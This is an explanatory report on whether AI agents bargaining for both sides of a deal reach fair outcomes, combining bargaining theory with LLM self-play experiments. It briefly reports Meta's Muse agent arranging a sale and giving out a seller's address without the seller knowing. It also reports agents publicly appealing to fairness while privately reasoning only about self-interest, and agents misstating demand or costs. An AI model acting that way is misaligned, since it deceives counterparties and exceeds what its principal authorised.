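# Do AI agents bargaining for both sides of a deal reach fair outcomes?

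## What is the claim, and what would count as a fair outcome?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and accepts offers for a person or a firm. Earlier programs could handle only the issues and moves that a programmer had listed beforehand. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, so they can haggle with anyone by email or chat. Here, an *agent* is an AI system, usually an LLM with instructions, that makes and accepts offers for a person or firm, called the *principal*.

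Most people rarely bargain over large sums, and when they do, it is against someone who does it for a living. A household may buy a car every five or six years. The salesperson closes deals every week, has software that shows what similar cars sold for last month, and can wait for a better offer. The strongest form of the claim is that a personal agent removes all of the buyer's handicaps. It can use the same market data and tactics as the salesperson, and it can write to twenty dealers in one evening while the buyer does something else. On this view, if the dealer uses an agent too, the two negotiators are about equally skilled, so neither should come out ahead and the deal should be fair.

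This argument assumes that the consumer lacks only things an agent can supply, such as skill, information and time, and not a better offer from another dealer. It also assumes that the two agents are about equal as negotiators, and concludes that their deals will be fair without settling what "fair" means.

### Who argues for it

Hardly anyone in the literature defends the whole chain. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues come closest in *The Coasean Singularity?* The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because of transaction costs, meaning the time and money spent finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. The paper's authors expect agents to cut those costs steeply. In home buying, where one side trades daily and the other once a decade, they expect agents to draw on millions of past transactions, "effectively giving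 every user the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". For used cars, they argue that an agent can cross-check records and catch discrepancies a buyer would need hours to find. They also argue that people often settle because haggling takes up their time, whereas an agent is limited by computing power, so it can start months early and run many negotiations at once.

Shahidi and colleagues decline to predict who will get the gains, because "efficiency improvements do not determine the distribution of rents". Rents are roughly what a party gets beyond the minimum it would have accepted. They note that price differences between sellers mostly persisted on the internet, though many economists had expected easier searching to eliminate them. Firms may respond to capable agents by making prices more confusing, or use the preferences that agents reveal to set a personal price for each customer.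 Some consumers will also rely on a "bowling-shoe" agent, the paper's term for one lent to users by the platform hosting the sale, which may steer them toward the platform's interests.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is bolder, imagining a tireless AI advocate for every person. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The idea is most interesting for weak parties. One resident of a poor neighbourhood has little leverage over a factory, but the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for tolerating its emissions. That leverage comes from the number of residents, so a better-spoken agent would not provide it to one resident alone, or to a lone car buyer, who has no such coalition.

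Consumer advocates stress access and loyalty. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary users help that lawyers, brokers and consultants now give mainly to the wealthy, and so shift power away from firms. They worry that consumers' agents may never get to negotiate, because platforms block agents through technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* proposes a "duty of loyalty" that would bind the provider to run the agent in the user's best interests. Even a loyal agent, though, can be outmatched. Pine AI, which sells an assistant that disputes bills and handles customer service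 for consumers, makes the claim without qualification, promising that the playing field between them and large companies "levels out".

Sceptics mostly question the assumption that both sides have equal agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents could narrow or widen existing gaps, depending on who can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many each side can run. Researchers featured in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* call bargaining between consumers' and merchants' agents "an inherently imbalanced game" because the agents differ so much in skill. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a problem that would remain even if the agents were equally capable. If people can choose how stubborn their agents are, each has a reason to choose a tougher one than the other side's, and the resulting "race to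 the bottom" could destroy the gains both sides hoped to make.

### What is in use in late 2026

In commercial use so far, usually only one side has an agent. The established case is purchasing departments. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that their agents already negotiate supplier contracts for the buying firm. The economic reason, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), is that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with one by one. Where those suppliers are small businesses without their own agents, the stronger party has gotten the technology first, which is the reverse of what the claim describes.

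Meta's personal agent Muse can handle consumers' sales on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse haggled with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that anyone was coming. Meta is investigating, and it is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. Muse was acting for the seller in that case. Having an agent on each side of a car sale is still a forecast. *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (Cerca News, 2026) reports a prediction by Yossi Levi, founder of the industry outlet Car Dealership Guy, that buyers' and dealers' agents will negotiate directly by 2029.

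Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run experiments in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of both sides. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents exchanged books among staff in six offices.

Anthropic has since faced the question of what such an agent should aim for. It has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client and still keep an eye on a fair result, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). An agent that serves only a car buyer's interests should aim for the lowest price the dealer will take, whether or not it is fair. In the book experiment, 凤凰网 reports, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that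 their own principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one. That may seem fair to the people who benefited, but like poor service to those whose agents accepted the lower-ranked books.

### The terms, with a used car

Suppose a dealer will sell a used car for $18,000 or more and a buyer will pay up to $22,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*: the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay. Neither side knows the other's. The gap between them, $4,000, is the *surplus*, and any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no deal. The *buyer share* is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the buyer:

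buyer share = ($22,000 − price) / $4,000

At the midpoint, $20,000, the buyer share is 50%. At $21,000 it is 25%, and at $19,000 it is 75%.

*Efficiency* is the fraction of the possible surplus that the parties realise, whoever gets it. If they sign at any price between the limits, efficiency is 100%; if they walk away, it is zero. If ninety of a hundred such negotiations end in a sale, efficiency is 90%, even if the dealer takes nearly all the surplus in each sale. A sale can also waste value. If the dealer could add a warranty that costs $300 to provide and is worth $800 to the buyer, the possible surplus rises from $4,000 to $4,500, and a sale without the warranty is only about 89% efficient. Whether the parties reach a deal, how much value it creates and who gets that value are therefore separate questions.

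An *outside option* is what a party can get elsewhere if this deal fails. The reservation price is often based on it. For example, the dealer's $18,000 may be what a wholesaler would pay for the car.

### Four meanings of "fair"

The simplest standard is an equal split of the surplus, which gives a price of $20,000. This ties the price to how badly the buyer wants the car, even though the rule looks neutral. A buyer whose limit is $19,000 would pay $18,500, so the first buyer pays $1,500 more for the same car. The first buyer's higher limit may reflect wealth, or a broken-down car and a job forty miles away, and the price rises in either case. Krier would let willingness to pay decide only commercial matters, and would give everyone an equal vote, whatever their wealth, on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

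An equal split also requires knowledge that neither side has. Say the dealer's agent overestimates the buyer's limit at $24,000, while the buyer's agent believes the dealer would take $16,000. Each proposes to meet in the middle, one at $21,000 and the other at $19,000, and each finds the other greedy. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a closely related problem and compresses it into a line: "Same fairness rule, different posterior, no trade." (A posterior is an estimate revised in the light of evidence.)

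Another standard is that the split should respect each side's outside options. Suppose a second customer offers the dealer $21,000. The dealer now gains nothing by selling to the first buyer for less, so only $1,000 remains for those two to divide, and the midpoint is $21,500. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both sides' gains over what they get without a deal, gives the same price. The buyer's share of the original $4,000 drops to 12.5%, so $21,500 fails the equal-split standard. An equal split would set the price at $20,000, which fails the outside-option standard because the dealer would rightly refuse it. Whether $21,500 is fair depends on whether the dealer is entitled to benefit from the luck of having a second customer.

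A third idea of fairness judges the procedure rather than the price. Both sides must follow the same rules, with the same right to refuse and the same protection against trickery. Two equally capable agents could bargain under such rules and settle on $21,200, a buyer share of 20%, and nobody would have grounds to complain about the process. An unfair procedure can also produce an even split. A dealer's agent might trick the buyer's agent into revealing the $22,000 limit, but the dealer might still accept $20,000 because it needs to clear the lot by the end of the month. Equal treatment can also mean treating all customers equally, and personalised prices make that standard harder to apply. Xie cites an estimate by Dubé and Misra that personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%, even though more than 60% of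 the consumers paid less.

Finally, one can ask the parties whether the deal was fair, but their answers depend heavily on what they compare the price with. A buyer who expected to pay $23,000 may be delighted with $21,500, and may resent paying $20,000 on hearing that a neighbour paid $19,000. Such resentment can also affect behaviour. In a field experiment by Anderson and Simester that Xie also recounts, a firm discounted items that customers had recently bought at a higher price, and the customers who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. The parties can also judge a deal only on the information they have. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals close to the middle of Anthropic's seven-point fairness scale, but none of them could see the other side's limit.

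The best evidence on what people treat as fair comes from the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But when Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled the results of 37 papers in 2004, they found an average offer of about 40% and a rejection rate of about 16%. Responders commonly reject around half of the offers below 20%. Offers also vary by culture. When Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. In the car example, a final price of $21,600 leaves the buyer $400 out of $4,000, and many people who knew this would refuse the deal. This willingness to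 refuse pushes proposers to offer more, though it also means losing some deals that would have benefited both sides. It works because both players know the size of the sum, which a car buyer doesn't.

Most experiments with LLM agents measure the buyer share, or each side's profit, and treat 50% as fair. They can do this because the experimenters write both sides' limits into the agents' instructions and so know the exact surplus, which almost nobody knows in a real sale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead compares its agents' results with a theoretical equilibrium, the result that fully rational parties would reach given what each of them knows. By that measure, an agent that takes 80% of the surplus does well if the theory gives its side 80%. In Project Swap, which involved trading books without prices, Anthropic had participants rank ten books and scored how well each agent represented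 its principal's tastes. When an experiment gives neither side an alternative to the deal, an equal split and a split that accounts for outside options both lead to the same $20,000, so an agent that reaches it may be following either principle or just meeting in the middle out of habit.

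## What does bargaining theory predict for two equally skilled agents?

Bargaining theory predicts the price that two fully rational parties, unaffected by habit, would agree on, given what each stands to gain from a deal and what each would have without one. For the used car, where the dealer will accept as little as $18,000 and the buyer will pay up to $22,000, the textbook answer is $20,000. That answer depends on the buyer and the dealer being in equally good positions, and having equally skilled negotiators doesn't make their positions equal.

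### Nash's solution

The modern theory goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which assumes two highly rational people who are "equal in bargaining skill" and know each other's preferences completely. Two excellent agents might be that rational and equally skilled, but neither knows the worst deal the other side would accept. This can stop the parties from agreeing at all, but the split can be unequal even when both sides have full information.

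Nash didn't model the haggling. He measured each outcome by its utility, a number for how much a person values it, with zero for no deal. He then listed four properties, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should have:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- The scale of the utility numbers makes no difference. Doubling all of the buyer's numbers describes the same preferences, so the price stays the same.
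- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing. If they would settle on $20,000 with every price open to them, they would still do so after a law banned prices above $21,000.
- If the two parties' possibilities are mirror images of each other, they get equal utility.

Nash proved that only the rule now named after him, which maximises the product of the two gains, has all four properties. If both simply count dollars, the price p of the car maximises

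(22,000 − p) × (p − 18,000)

At $21,000 the product is 1,000 × 3,000, or 3 million. At $20,000 it is 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, the largest product any price gives.

Because the scale of utility makes no difference, Nash's proof rescales both parties' utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each of them exactly 1. No available deal can then give the two a total above 2. If one did, a suitably weighted coin toss between it and the deal that gives each party 1 would have a product above 1, but 1 is already the largest product available. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetric set of imaginary deals whose totals never exceed 2. In that larger set, the first and fourth axioms imply that each party gets 1. The parties did not choose any of the imaginary deals, so by the third axiom they still each get 1 when those deals are removed.

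The equality in the result comes from the fourth axiom, which Nash said "expresses equality of bargaining skill". He assumed it, and did not derive it from anything skilled negotiators do. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes what remains without it. The parties then maximise

(22,000 − p)^w × (p − 18,000)^(1 − w)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the buyer's bargaining power. For the car, the buyer share simply equals w. If w is 0.25 the price is $21,000, which satisfies the other three axioms just as well as $20,000 does. And even with the fourth axiom in place, equal skill guarantees equal gains only when the parties' possibilities mirror each other.

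Nash wrote of deals that the two parties might accept as "fair bargains", but economists mostly treat his solution as a forecast, which only has to be right about what rational parties would do, however lopsided the result. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) state in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that this kind of theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is. Kıbrıs notes that one can also read a bargaining rule as advice to an arbitrator, and then it needs a moral defence.

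### A nervous buyer pays more

Nash's axioms apply to utility, and people differ in how their utility grows with money. Suppose the dealer, who sells hundreds of cars a year, values every dollar equally, while the buyer's utility is the square root of the money gained. A gain of $4,000 is then worth only twice as much to the buyer as a gain of $1,000. The buyer would therefore accept a certain $1,000 instead of a 50% chance of $4,000, a preference economists call risk aversion.

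If x is the buyer's gain in dollars, Nash's product becomes √x × (4,000 − x), which is largest when x is a third of the surplus. The buyer gains $1,333 and pays $20,667. The price is above the midpoint because, starting from an even split, shifting 10% of the buyer's gain to the dealer lowers the buyer's utility by only about 5% but raises the dealer's by 10%, so the product goes up. Kıbrıs gets the same one-third share in an example about a country negotiating tariffs with the European Union, and cites a general theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under Nash's rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

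Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, rejected Nash's third axiom, that removing deals nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Their own axioms lead to a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the best result it could hope for. A ban on prices above $21,000 would then change the price, because the dealer could hope to gain at most $3,000 and the buyer $4,000. If each side's utility equals its dollar gain, the price falls to $19,714. Without the ban, and with the square-root buyer, each side gets about 62% of its best possible utility. The buyer then gets only about 38% of the money, a gain of $1,528, and pays $20,472. This is somewhat better for the buyer than the price under Nash's rule, but still above the midpoint.

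This result depends on its assumptions. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) replace the usual theory of choice under risk with one by the economist Menahem Yaari, and find that risk aversion then has no effect unless the bargaining outcome is itself random. The effect can also reverse when the deal is risky. If the car might turn out to be worse than no car, a cautious buyer will accept the deal only at a lower price.

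More importantly for delegation, an agent can hide its principal's risk aversion. Kıbrıs recounts a result by Crawford and Varian in which each side declares a utility function, true or not, and Nash's rule then sets the terms. Each side does best by declaring as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other declares, and when they are dividing a single good they end up with equal shares. A buyer who would give in under pressure could therefore gain a lot from an agent that shows no fear of losing the car. The bluff carries no risk in the model, because the parties always reach a deal. If real negotiations can fail, it exposes the buyer to a risk that the buyer would have paid to avoid.

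### The price of waiting

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein replaced the axioms with an explicit procedure. The seller proposes a division of the surplus. The buyer accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round. They alternate until one side accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds, but the deal is worth less to both sides after each delay. Each side's *patience*, or discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 giving the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round. At a patience of 0.9, a gain of $1,000 in the next round is worth $900 now.

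Rubinstein's parties take a threat seriously only if carrying it out would benefit whoever makes it. A dealer can call an offer final, but the buyer can ignore that if the dealer would still do better by listening to a counteroffer. (A dealer who could make the threat binding would be in a much stronger position.)

Let d1 be the patience of the seller, who proposes first, and d2 the patience of the buyer. Write S for the seller's share of the surplus in any round where the seller proposes, and B for the buyer's share in any round where the buyer proposes. The bargaining has no fixed end, so every round with the same proposer looks the same, and the solution takes three steps:

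1. A buyer who refuses will get B one round later, which is worth d2 × B now. The seller offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so S = 1 − d2 × B.
2. A seller who refuses the buyer's offer will get S one round later, which is worth d1 × S now. So B = 1 − d1 × S.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives S = 1 − d2 × (1 − d1 × S), and solving for S gives

S = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

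Binmore and colleagues reproduce a proof by Shaked and Sutton that no other result is possible. The proof applies the same reasoning to the best and worst payoffs each party could get in any equilibrium and shows that the two are equal. The parties agree in the first round, so the delays that set the price never happen.

For the car, with one round a week, the formula gives these prices:

| Seller's patience | Buyer's patience | First to propose | Price | Buyer share |
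|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Seller | $20,105 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Buyer | $19,895 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Seller | $21,243 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Buyer | $20,919 | 27% |

Both agents negotiate flawlessly in all four rows. The buyer with a patience of 0.7 may urgently need a car, and the dealer's agent knows that waiting another week would hurt this buyer more than it would hurt the dealer. In general, Binmore and colleagues write, "it always pays to be more patient".

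Software agents can exchange a hundred offers in under an hour. This speed removes the advantage of going first, but the more patient side keeps its advantage. As rounds get shorter, the split comes to depend on the ratio between the two sides' rates of impatience, which doesn't change with the length of a round. With the patience levels in the last two rows, the price settles at about $21,088 whoever starts.

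Very fast bargaining can also make the theory's prediction less certain. Binmore and colleagues show that when two equally patient parties divide a dollar in whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium if their patience is above 0.99 per round. They judge that this seldom matters in practice. But a patience of 0.9 per week is about 0.99999 per minute, so two agents that trade offers every minute in whole dollars would be well inside the range where any price can be an equilibrium. Something other than rational calculation, such as a shared habit of meeting in the middle, would then have to determine the price.

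Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost for each round of delay, which gives more lopsided results. Suppose the buyer pays $50 a day for a rental car, while keeping the unsold car on the lot costs the dealer $10 a day. If the dealer proposes first, the only equilibrium is a price of $22,000, which gives the dealer the whole surplus. The same would be true if the buyer's cost were only $11 a day. If the two costs were equal, the model would allow many different prices, some of which the parties might reach only after a delay. So even identical bargainers in identical positions could rationally agree on a price other than $20,000.

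Patience matters less when the main reason to settle is the risk of an accident that would hit both sides at once, such as a hailstorm that wrecks the car. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compared impatience with the risk that something will end the talks. In both cases, the result approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, provided his formula is applied with the right utilities and no-deal point. By the formula in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, if an accident that left both sides with nothing happened once a week on average, the buyer with a patience of 0.7 would pay about $20,204 instead of $21,088.

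Evidence from real negotiations also suggests that patience helps. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which buyers and sellers took turns making offers. More patient buyers paid lower prices, according to the summary in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026).

### What a rival offer is worth

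Suppose another dealer offers the buyer an identical car for $19,500. The buyer would pay up to $22,000, so the buyer would gain $2,500 by taking that offer. How much should this lower the first dealer's price?

A common method treats the rival offer as the disagreement point, meaning what the buyer has if the talks fail. Rong and Tang (2026) use this version of Nash's formula in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*. The buyer would gain $2,500 from the rival offer, which leaves $1,500 of the surplus to split equally. The buyer's total gain is then $3,250, and the price is $18,750, which is $750 below the rival's. The same formula gives the $21,500 price when a second customer offers the dealer $21,000.

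Binmore, Rubinstein, Shaked and Sutton, writing in various combinations in the 1980s, argued for a different answer, which economists call the outside-option principle. The buyer gets nothing from the rival offer until they leave, and the threat to leave is believable only if they would gain more by leaving than by haggling. With equal patience and rapid offers, the buyer would gain $2,000 by haggling. They would gain $2,500 by leaving, so the dealer has to take the threat seriously. But the dealer only needs to match the rival offer, because the buyer cannot get more than $2,500 by leaving, so the price is $19,500.

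The two methods differ even more when the rival offer is weak. An offer of $20,500 would give the buyer a gain of $1,500, less than haggling would. Counting it as the disagreement point still lowers the price to $19,250, while under the outside-option principle the price stays at $20,000. The principle also limits how much the dealer can gain from the second customer's $21,000 offer. The first buyer would have to match that offer, but not pay the $21,500 it would imply as a disagreement point.

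Which method is right depends on how talks end. If they might collapse by accident, leaving the buyer to fall back on the rival's car, the rival offer belongs in the disagreement point and $18,750 is the better forecast. If they end only when someone chooses to leave, $19,500 is the better forecast. In the standard model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Shaked in which a party can leave right after the other side refuses, as might happen when traders make quick binding deals by telephone. That variant has several equilibria, and the other side believes the threat to leave in only some of them. Seemingly technical rules of a negotiating platform, such as when a party can leave, could therefore change the price a lot.

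Experiments give the principle some support. In *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), its predictions did well compared with those of the conventional method. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) cites a study by Jäger and colleagues in which wages barely responded to sharp increases in unemployment benefits, which makes sense if few workers could credibly threaten to choose unemployment over a job. But *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied patience, outside options, the risk of breakdown and who moved first, and found that people's behaviour largely refuted the theory's predictions. Those without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and deals were often inefficient. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory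 predicted bigger differences. The models seem to predict who will gain from a change in position better than they predict the price.

Outside options usually come from other people's bargains, so equally skilled negotiators can get very unequal shares. In one of Rong and Tang's examples, two buyers want the only item for sale and value it equally. The seller gets the entire surplus, because the buyer who is left out would always pay slightly more. If two buyers would each pay up to $22,000 for the only car available, the price would rise to $22,000, however good their agents were.

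Talamàs gives a less extreme example, in which people pair up to open restaurants. A chef and a maître d' can earn 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, and a cook and a manager 50. The chef and the maître d' are each other's best partners, so they split their 100 equally. A manager who wants to work with a chef must leave the chef 50 and so keeps 30 of their 80. A cook who wants to work with a manager must leave the manager that same 30, so even a cook who negotiates as well as the manager keeps only 20 of their 50.

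### Is equal skill still a gain?

When both agents are perfectly skilled, the deal mostly reflects the bargaining positions of the people they represent. They split the gains equally if those people are equally patient, have equally good alternatives, and are equally able to bear risk (or can hide that they aren't). A defender of the original claim could still argue that removing differences in skill makes deals fairer. For example, an impatient buyer who also negotiates badly has two disadvantages, and a skilled agent removes the second.

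Bergemann and colleagues report that experienced players captured more of the surplus in the eBay data, so a novice may save money by using an agent. Suppose a novice buyer with a patience of 0.7 would have paid $21,700 without help. With agents on both sides and the dealer's agent proposing first, the price is $21,243, a saving of $457. The agent may also make waiting easier for the buyer by taking over the haggling. If that raises the buyer's patience from 0.7 to 0.8, the price drops to $20,857. The buyer's agent can also look for rival offers, although the dealer's agent can look for rival buyers too.

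The reply is weaker where skill had been making up for a bad position. Suppose a former car salesman urgently needs a car and is buying from a private seller who is patient but hates haggling. If they bargain for themselves, they might settle on $20,400. If both use perfect agents, the price rises to $21,243, because the buyer loses the advantage of skill while the seller keeps the advantage of patience. The procedure is more equal, since neither side can outtalk the other, but the surplus is divided less equally than before.

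So the reply succeeds if fairness means that neither side can win by being the better talker. If fairness means an equal split, the reply works best where skill and position favour the same side. Car dealers usually have both, so buyers facing them would probably gain. But most of what the impatient buyer pays above the midpoint comes from needing the car now. A free loan car that raised the buyer's patience from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the price from $21,243 to $20,105, which no improvement in the buyer's agent could do.

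## When the same model bargains for both sides, does it split the surplus evenly?

In self-play, the same model acts for both the buyer and the seller, but this doesn't guarantee an even split. Some models divide the surplus about evenly, while others give most of it to the buyer or to the seller. A model can be better at buying than at selling, so two copies of it may be unevenly matched.

### Nine models and a supply contract

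The largest set of self-play results comes from Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which covers 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One agent plays a manufacturer that can make a product for $30 a unit, and the other plays a shop that can sell it for $60. They negotiate how many units the shop will buy and the total price.

Customers will want either about 80 units or about 40. The shop's agent knows which, while the manufacturer's agent knows only that the two are equally likely. The quantity determines how much value the deal creates, which is at most about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The payment divides that value between the two sides. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. Their instructions include the profit formulas and both sides' patience,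 but no advice on what to offer.

In the main self-play experiment, each model negotiated with itself 240 times, under four combinations of patience. These are the average buyer shares:

| Model | Maker | All patience settings | Both sides equally patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 54% | 56% |
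| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 51% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 53% | 56% |
| Theoretical prediction | | 45% | 51% |

The company averages over all settings are 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Qwen. The last column is the better test of the claim, because the two sides are equally patient and theory predicts a nearly equal split. The nine models average 51.5% in that column, almost exactly the prediction. But a person would use a single model, and the models' shares differ. If those shares applied to the used car, two Qwen3-Max agents would settle at about $18,400 and two GPT-5.2 agents at about $20,400, with the same buyer, dealer and car.

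The instructions don't easily explain these differences, because every model got the same ones. They describe the buyer's knowledge of demand as an advantage and the seller's ignorance as a disadvantage, which might encourage buyers to ask for more, yet OpenAI's models still favoured the seller. Persuasive language doesn't explain the differences between companies either. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, Qwen3-Max buyers still got 91% and GPT-5.2 buyers 41%. (GPT-4o-mini was less stable, and its buyers' share rose from 40% to 64%.) More reasoning didn't make GPT-5.2's splits more even. Its buyers got 41% at the lowest reasoning setting and 37% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance.

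Liang and Xu suspect that differences in training are the cause, but can't say which ones. One clue is that when Qwen3-Max sold to other companies' models, it mostly responded to offers by asking for its costs plus a small margin, which leaves nearly all the surplus to the buyer. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as companies update their models, so a buyer choosing an agent couldn't rely on last year's figures.

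The agents were much better at reaching deals than at dividing the gains evenly. They agreed in 98.9% of the self-play negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, ignoring the cost of delay. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong quantity. Shops with high demand should have ordered 80 units but ordered 74 on average, possibly because some of their agents pretended demand was low to pay less.

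The agents were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average where the theory predicts 1.25. At the patience levels in their instructions, the delay and the other losses left only 66% of the possible surplus. That loss is partly artificial, since two programs can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test.

Weaker models made a more basic mistake. Each company's oldest model in the test agreed to deals in which one side lost money. This happened in 19% of those models' deals and in none of the strongest models' deals. In one case, a seller whose costs were $1,350 offered 45 units for $900, a loss of $450, and told the buyer that this price would cover its costs. Having equally capable copies of such a model on both sides does not protect either principal from a loss like this.

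### Patience matters less than theory predicts

In Rubinstein's model, the split depends on how patient each side is. An early experiment seemed to show LLM agents following this model. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over a single item. When neither agent knew the other's limit, the average price differed from the midpoint by no more than about 9% of the surplus, or roughly $350 for the used car.

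In the trials where both agents knew both limits, Deng and colleagues kept the buyer's limit fixed and varied the seller's. The seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's formula predicts for two parties whose patience doesn't change. But the researchers inferred the agents' discount factors, which measure patience, from the prices instead of setting them in advance. Almost any constant share would therefore have matched the formula for some level of patience, even if an agent always held out for 60% from habit.

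They also told some agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, and prices moved in the expected direction. But that instruction also told the agents to settle for a slightly worse price if necessary, so they could have just been following it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents sometimes treated their limit as a target and compromised on it, so the researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the limit was absolute.

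Liang and Xu set a harder test by giving both agents the discount factors in advance. The averages over all nine models were:

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer share in theory | Buyer share with LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The second row uses the same patience levels as the previous section's example of a hurried car buyer, who paid at least $20,919 under Rubinstein's formula. At the agents' average share, that buyer would pay about $19,950, nearly the same as a buyer who wasn't in a hurry. Going first also mattered very little. Buyers got 54% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 53% when they didn't, even though both agents were told in their instructions that the proposer gets the larger share.

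Part of this pull towards the middle comes from averaging very different models. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, buyers got 23% of the surplus with OpenAI's models and 29% with Google's. These models responded to the buyer's weak position, but gave the buyer about twice what theory predicts. With Qwen's models, the impatient buyer got 68%. When the patience levels were reversed, buyers got 63% with OpenAI's models, again closer to the middle than the 91% that theory predicts.

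If fairness means an equal split, this is encouraging, because the agents partly protect whoever is in a hurry. But it doesn't show that they care about fairness, since two agents with similar habits may just end up in the middle. Liang and Xu had another LLM compare each agent's messages with its private reasoning. It flagged 56% of turns as appealing to fairness in public while reasoning only about self-interest in private. No human checked those labels, so the exact figure is doubtful.

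The patient side also has reason to object. A dealer who could in theory get 87% of the surplus, but whose agent gets 60%, may look for a better agent or better instructions.

### Giving an agent someone else's patience

One such instruction is the discount factor, which sets how patient the agent is. A person's real patience depends on how much they lose by waiting, but they can give their agent any number. Liang and Xu tested whether principals would gain by giving their agent a different discount factor from their own, while the other agent's stayed at 0.9.

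For sellers, the results mostly fit the theory. When the seller's real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions said 0.9. When it was 0.9, none of the models did better if the instructions gave a lower number. So an impatient seller can often gain by using an agent that acts patient.

When the buyer's real patience was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as the buyer if the instructions gave a lower number, which contradicts the rule that more patience always helps. One possible reason is that the buyer lost less to delay. In the table above, lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 shortened negotiations from 3.39 rounds to 3.09 and hardly changed the average split. Liang and Xu found that the gain could also come from better terms or from more deals closing, depending on the model. The gain was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at $278 per contract.

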